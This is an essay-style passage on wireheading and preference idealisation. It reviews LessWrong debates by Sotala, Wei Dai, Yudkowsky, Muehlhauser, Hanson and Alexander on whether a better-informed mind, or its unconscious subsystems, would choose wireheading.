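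In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010), Kaj Sotala argued that refusing the wire can't be an error. He disagreed with people who say we would be glad of the wire once we had it, arguing that this depends on the wire. Because wanting and liking are separate, one wire might make you crave more, another might leave you indifferent to whether it continued, and a third might make you enjoy every minute while wanting it to stop.

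Even if you were certain to approve of wireheading afterwards, that wouldn't show that you were mistaken before. Sotala imagined an "anti-wirehead", a person whose brain has been rewired so that they feel excruciating pain and compulsively try to keep feeling it. We wouldn't say that this person had discovered an error in their old wish to avoid agony. With the right technology, someone could make anyone prefer anything, so your changed self's approval doesn't oblige you to agree now. One reader went further and said that rewiring a person's brain is acceptable only if they gave informed consent beforehand.

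Sotala concluded that people can be mistaken about whether they will like something but not about whether they want it. This seems too strong. One commenter described a man who doesn't want to try sushi, gives in to a friend, and then eats it all the time. We would normally say he had been mistaken not to want it. But if someone forced a committed vegetarian to eat beef, and the vegetarian was very distressed but liked it too much to stop, we might say the vegetarian had been right not to want it. Another commenter suggested that the important difference is what people expect. The man expected the sushi to taste bad, and it didn't. Someone who refuses the wire expects enormous pleasure, and that expectation may be accurate.

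Sotala's post was partly a response to Wei Dai, who had suggested that a well-designed AI might tell us that we would prefer to be wireheads if we knew what it felt like. In the comments, Wei Dai defended this by listing ways in which wants can change and saying which of them he found acceptable:

| What changes the want | Is the change acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Settling a logical question, learning new evidence, or correcting an old error in reasoning | Yes |
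| Making a new error in reasoning, or suffering brain damage | No |
| Forgetting something, altering the brain on purpose, or anything else | It depends |

He counted learning what wireheading feels like as new evidence, and compared it to choosing between two ice creams without knowing how either tastes. You pick the red one because you like red, but an AI predicts that you would pick the blue one if you knew the flavours. Sotala agreed that he would switch, because the prediction would help him get what he already wanted. But someone who wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue would keep the red one. Similarly, someone may want the best life that doesn't come from a wire, and already accept that the wire would feel better.

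Another commenter called that preference neurotic, arguing that there is no sharp line between wireheading and ordinary improvements to the mind. You would welcome a small improvement, your improved self would welcome the next, and eventually you would want to be a wirehead. But you can approve of each step without approving of where the steps lead. Suppose each improvement makes you 10% less attached to your children. After twenty improvements, you have about 12% of your original attachment, and you cared less about them at each decision than at the one before. A current-value agent could foresee this and refuse to start.

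It's also unclear whether anyone could learn what wireheading feels like without being changed by it. Sotala considered an AI that adds a memory of wireheading to a simulation of someone's mind. He thought the memory wouldn't change what the person wanted, because they already knew that wireheading feels better than anything else. If the AI also attached strong emotions to the memory, the simulated person might want to wirehead, but then the AI would have altered their motives as well as informing them.

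### What someone would want if they knew more

Wei Dai's suggestion is an example of idealisation, which means treating what someone would want with more knowledge and better reasoning as what they really want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded LessWrong, proposed guiding a future AI with a version of idealisation called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

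Idealisation works well for mistakes about how to get something. A man about to drink petrol because he thinks it's gin would put down the glass if he knew what was in it. Idealisation also works for the paperclip machine, because an engineer could find its goal in its program and make it more intelligent without changing that goal. A human mind contains conflicting urges, habits and principles, and nobody can look up its goal, so someone has to decide which changes to the mind count as improvements.

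One form of idealisation might have a person read every book and hear every argument. Another might also have them experience everything, including the wire. If the wire affected them as addictive drugs affect many users, they would favour wireheading, and they would probably also approve of the process that convinced them. Their approval would be poor evidence that the process was sound, because people who join cults often approve of how they were converted.

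A reward-driven subsystem is even harder to idealise. When the model-free learner pressed a button by accident, the value it assigned to pressing rose from 0 to 50. If that value is an estimate of reward, 0 was too low and the press provided new evidence, which is the kind of change Wei Dai accepted. If the value is more like a preference, the press altered the preference, as a first dose of a drug might. A person can read about a drug without coming to want it, but a model-free learner can learn about a reward only by changing the values that drive its behaviour.

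To give such a learner full information, we would have to let it try everything, and it would end up pressing the button. This is probably the best argument that a better-informed subsystem would choose wireheading. But it doesn't show that the subsystem wanted to wirehead before it tried it, or that wireheading is worth choosing, just as addiction doesn't show that heroin is worth taking.

In the comments on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, one reader raised the more general problem that a physical description of a brain doesn't include preferences, so we have to interpret it to find any. Wei Dai suggested comparing the brain with every possible machine for pursuing every possible goal, including flawed machines, to find which ones matched. He acknowledged that two goals might match the same object, and we would then need a theory of which machine was more flawed.

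The dieter's urge, like the neural circuit that responds to artificial sweetener, can be described as either a flawed reward-seeker or a flawed food-seeker. We have to decide which it is before we can know what a smarter version would correct.

### Whose wants to idealise

Idealising a whole person also means deciding which parts of the mind count. Wei Dai offered three possible answers for a simplified model of the mind in which an unconscious part controls a conscious one.

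One option is to treat the mind as a single agent. The goals of the unconscious part are then the real ones, and the conscious part is like a subroutine that helps achieve them. Another is to count only the conscious part, perhaps because only conscious beings matter morally. But its interests change whenever the unconscious part alters them, so the result would depend on when we asked. Wei Dai thought this randomness seemed wrong, although a commenter pointed out that chance also plays a large part in whom we fall in love with, and realising this doesn't usually make us love them less. The remaining option is a compromise between the two parts.

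The choice can reverse the verdict on the wire:

| Whose wants count | If the unconscious wants status and power (Wei Dai's model) | If the unconscious wants reward (the four-step argument) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent, with goals set by the unconscious | Refuse | Accept |
| The conscious part alone | Refuse, unless idealisation removes its aversion to wireheading | Refuse, if the person objects |
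| A compromise | Probably refuse | Depends on how much each part counts |

In Wei Dai's model, the conscious part of the mind got its aversion to wireheading from the unconscious part. If we treat this aversion as one of the conscious part's own values, the conscious part would refuse to wirehead. If we treat the aversion as manipulation and remove it, the conscious part may agree to wirehead, unless its other interests outweigh the pleasure.

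A compromise also needs a way to compare how strongly each part wants things. Suppose the conscious part scores ordinary life at 10 and the wire at 2, while the unconscious part scores ordinary life at 1 and the wire at 5. Adding the scores gives 11 for ordinary life and 7 for the wire. But if we multiply the unconscious part's scores by ten, the totals become 20 for ordinary life and 52 for the wire. Multiplying the scores doesn't change what the unconscious part prefers, so we can't work out from its preferences which scale to use. A commenter on Sotala's post noticed the same difficulty with combining the preferences of a person's present and future selves.

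In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser suggested another way to divide the mind, into planning, habit and Pavlovian systems. He thought that on reflection he might accept an idealised version of the planning system's preferences as his own. He would reject the outputs of the other two systems, which he considered dumb. He admitted that nobody knew whether the planning system had coherent preferences.

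Under this proposal, the habit system's preferences wouldn't count in the decision about wireheading, even if a smarter version of it would choose to wirehead. But the planner might not have all the values people want to keep. Yudkowsky was suspicious of such a convenient answer and imagined someone objecting later, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" One reader felt that the calculating part of their mind would happily kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that something more like an automatic avoidance of unpleasantness held them back. If that's right, a planner on its own might accept wireheading even when the whole person would find it repellent.

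Another commenter asked where the planner's goals come from. If it gets them from the brain's innate responses to reward, then leaving out the other systems wouldn't remove their influence. The planner's judgment of wireheading would depend on whether those responses had taught it to value food and company or the reward signal itself.

Another worry was that Muehlhauser's proposal might give us a world that we want today but won't enjoy tomorrow, since much of our enjoyment may come from instinct. Muehlhauser replied that on reflection we would want to redesign our minds so that we felt pleasure when we got what we wanted, or whenever we chose. But feeling pleasure whenever we choose is close to wireheading, so the planner might still want something like a wire.

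One reader asked why we should change what we enjoy to match what we want, rather than the reverse. Another imagined a woman who craves a pickle milkshake but would find it disgusting. We could tell her she wouldn't like it, remove her craving, or alter her tongue so that she would like it. Even if we knew all the facts about milkshakes, we wouldn't know which to do.

### Hanson and Alexander on compromise

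Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* ends by asking about unconscious minds, "who cares what they think?" Robin Hanson objected, though he said he had never claimed that the unconscious was right and the conscious mind wrong. He wanted the conflicting parts of a person to make peace, but the people he had argued with at a recent meetup all preferred to keep fighting.

A comment on Wei Dai's post, apparently by Hanson, explains how the conscious and unconscious parts of a mind might compromise. In the model, the unconscious part keeps having to adjust the conscious part's values, and the conscious part can't anticipate the changes. Both might benefit if the conscious part adopted values that needed less adjustment. The disadvantage is that a person with less internal conflict might have to be more honest about wanting status, and hypocrisy is useful because people who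 sincerely believe in their noble motives are better at winning others over.

Wei Dai then asked whether the conscious part would still owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI. The reply was that neither part of a human mind can function without the other, so a takeover would require redesigning the whole mind. Yudkowsky doubted the unconscious part was someone who could be owed anything. He thought evolution had left us with pleasures and pains that no longer serve a coherent purpose. He felt no sympathy for their source, but considered them too much a part of us to remove.

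In his 2011 post, Alexander argued that we should negotiate only with intelligent beings. He thought the unconscious couldn't understand a deal and would go on seeking reward and avoiding punishment whatever the conscious mind agreed to. He accepted that suppressing every urge could backfire, just as putting out every small forest fire leaves more fuel for a big one. But foresters let some fires burn to prevent worse ones, not out of fairness to the fire. Alexander admitted he was hardly neutral, since his thoughts and the words he was typing were on the conscious mind's side.

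Readers reported mixed results from bargaining with themselves. One said it had worked where nothing else had, although they had sometimes got away with breaking the deal. Another thought that unconscious parts make bad trading partners because they can't follow long-term plans and their priorities change. The woman with an electrode in her thalamus similarly kept changing her mind about it.

If Alexander is right, bargaining with the unconscious won't work. The unconscious could still have interests, since babies can't keep agreements either and we consider theirs. To dismiss its interests, Alexander needs his other argument, that urges aren't preferences. A reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder gave an example that supports him. People with the disorder may touch a red dish every time they go out the back door, because of a nagging fear that their mother will die if they don't. They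 know the dish has no effect on her, and both the compulsion and the attempt to satisfy it are uncomfortable. Another reader pointed out that the ritual does achieve something, because completing it relieves anxiety. But it would be strange to conclude that part of the person has an interest in touching dishes that the rest of them ought to respect.

If the unconscious does have interests and they concern only reward, the kind of compromise Hanson wanted might allow occasional wireheading in an otherwise normal life. But this would be done to be fair to both parts, and wouldn't mean the conscious part had been wrong about wireheading.

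### Whether it would still be the same subsystem

A subsystem smart enough to understand an electrode could probably understand an agreement too, so Alexander's reason for refusing to negotiate might not apply to it. But the dieter doesn't have that smarter subsystem. Its choice would be evidence about her urge only if it and the urge are the same subsystem in some important sense.

A mind can change a great deal and still seem to be the same mind. A commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that a boy whose conscious wishes always won would be stuck with a love of sweets and video games and a dislike of girls. Another commenter was glad to have outgrown such things, but said the changes were "tantamount to death" for the person he had been fifteen years earlier. Even so, an adult shares a body and many memories with the child they once were, and can often explain how one set of interests led to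 another.

A habit would have much less in common with its smarter version, because a stored number doesn't determine how to rank futures. Engineers could upgrade the overtrained rat's habit to rank futures by pellets, by reward signal or by stored values. Engineers who chose different rankings could each claim to have preserved the original, and we couldn't tell from the habit which of them was right.

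A defender of the four-step argument might choose the version that seeks the reward signal, because that signal trained the habit. But this assumes that whatever trained a system is also its goal. Tyler objected to the same assumption in the original argument about reinforcement learners.

The brain already contains something like an upgraded habit. A person has habits, but also a planner, memories and sometimes knowledge of electrodes. If adding these to a habit makes it smarter, then the upgrade has already happened, and most people still say they would refuse wireheading. The defender can reply that the planner has its own values and overrules the habit. That may be true, but a different planner would also need its own values.

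The answer could be different for a more complex subsystem. The rats that ran to the salt lever seem to have used a memory of how salt tasted. A smarter version that kept looking for salt would more plausibly be the same subsystem than one that tried to stimulate its own dopamine neurons. A part of a person that already acted in order to raise its reward signal could learn about electrodes and remain the same subsystem, but the dieter's craving doesn't show that she has such a part.
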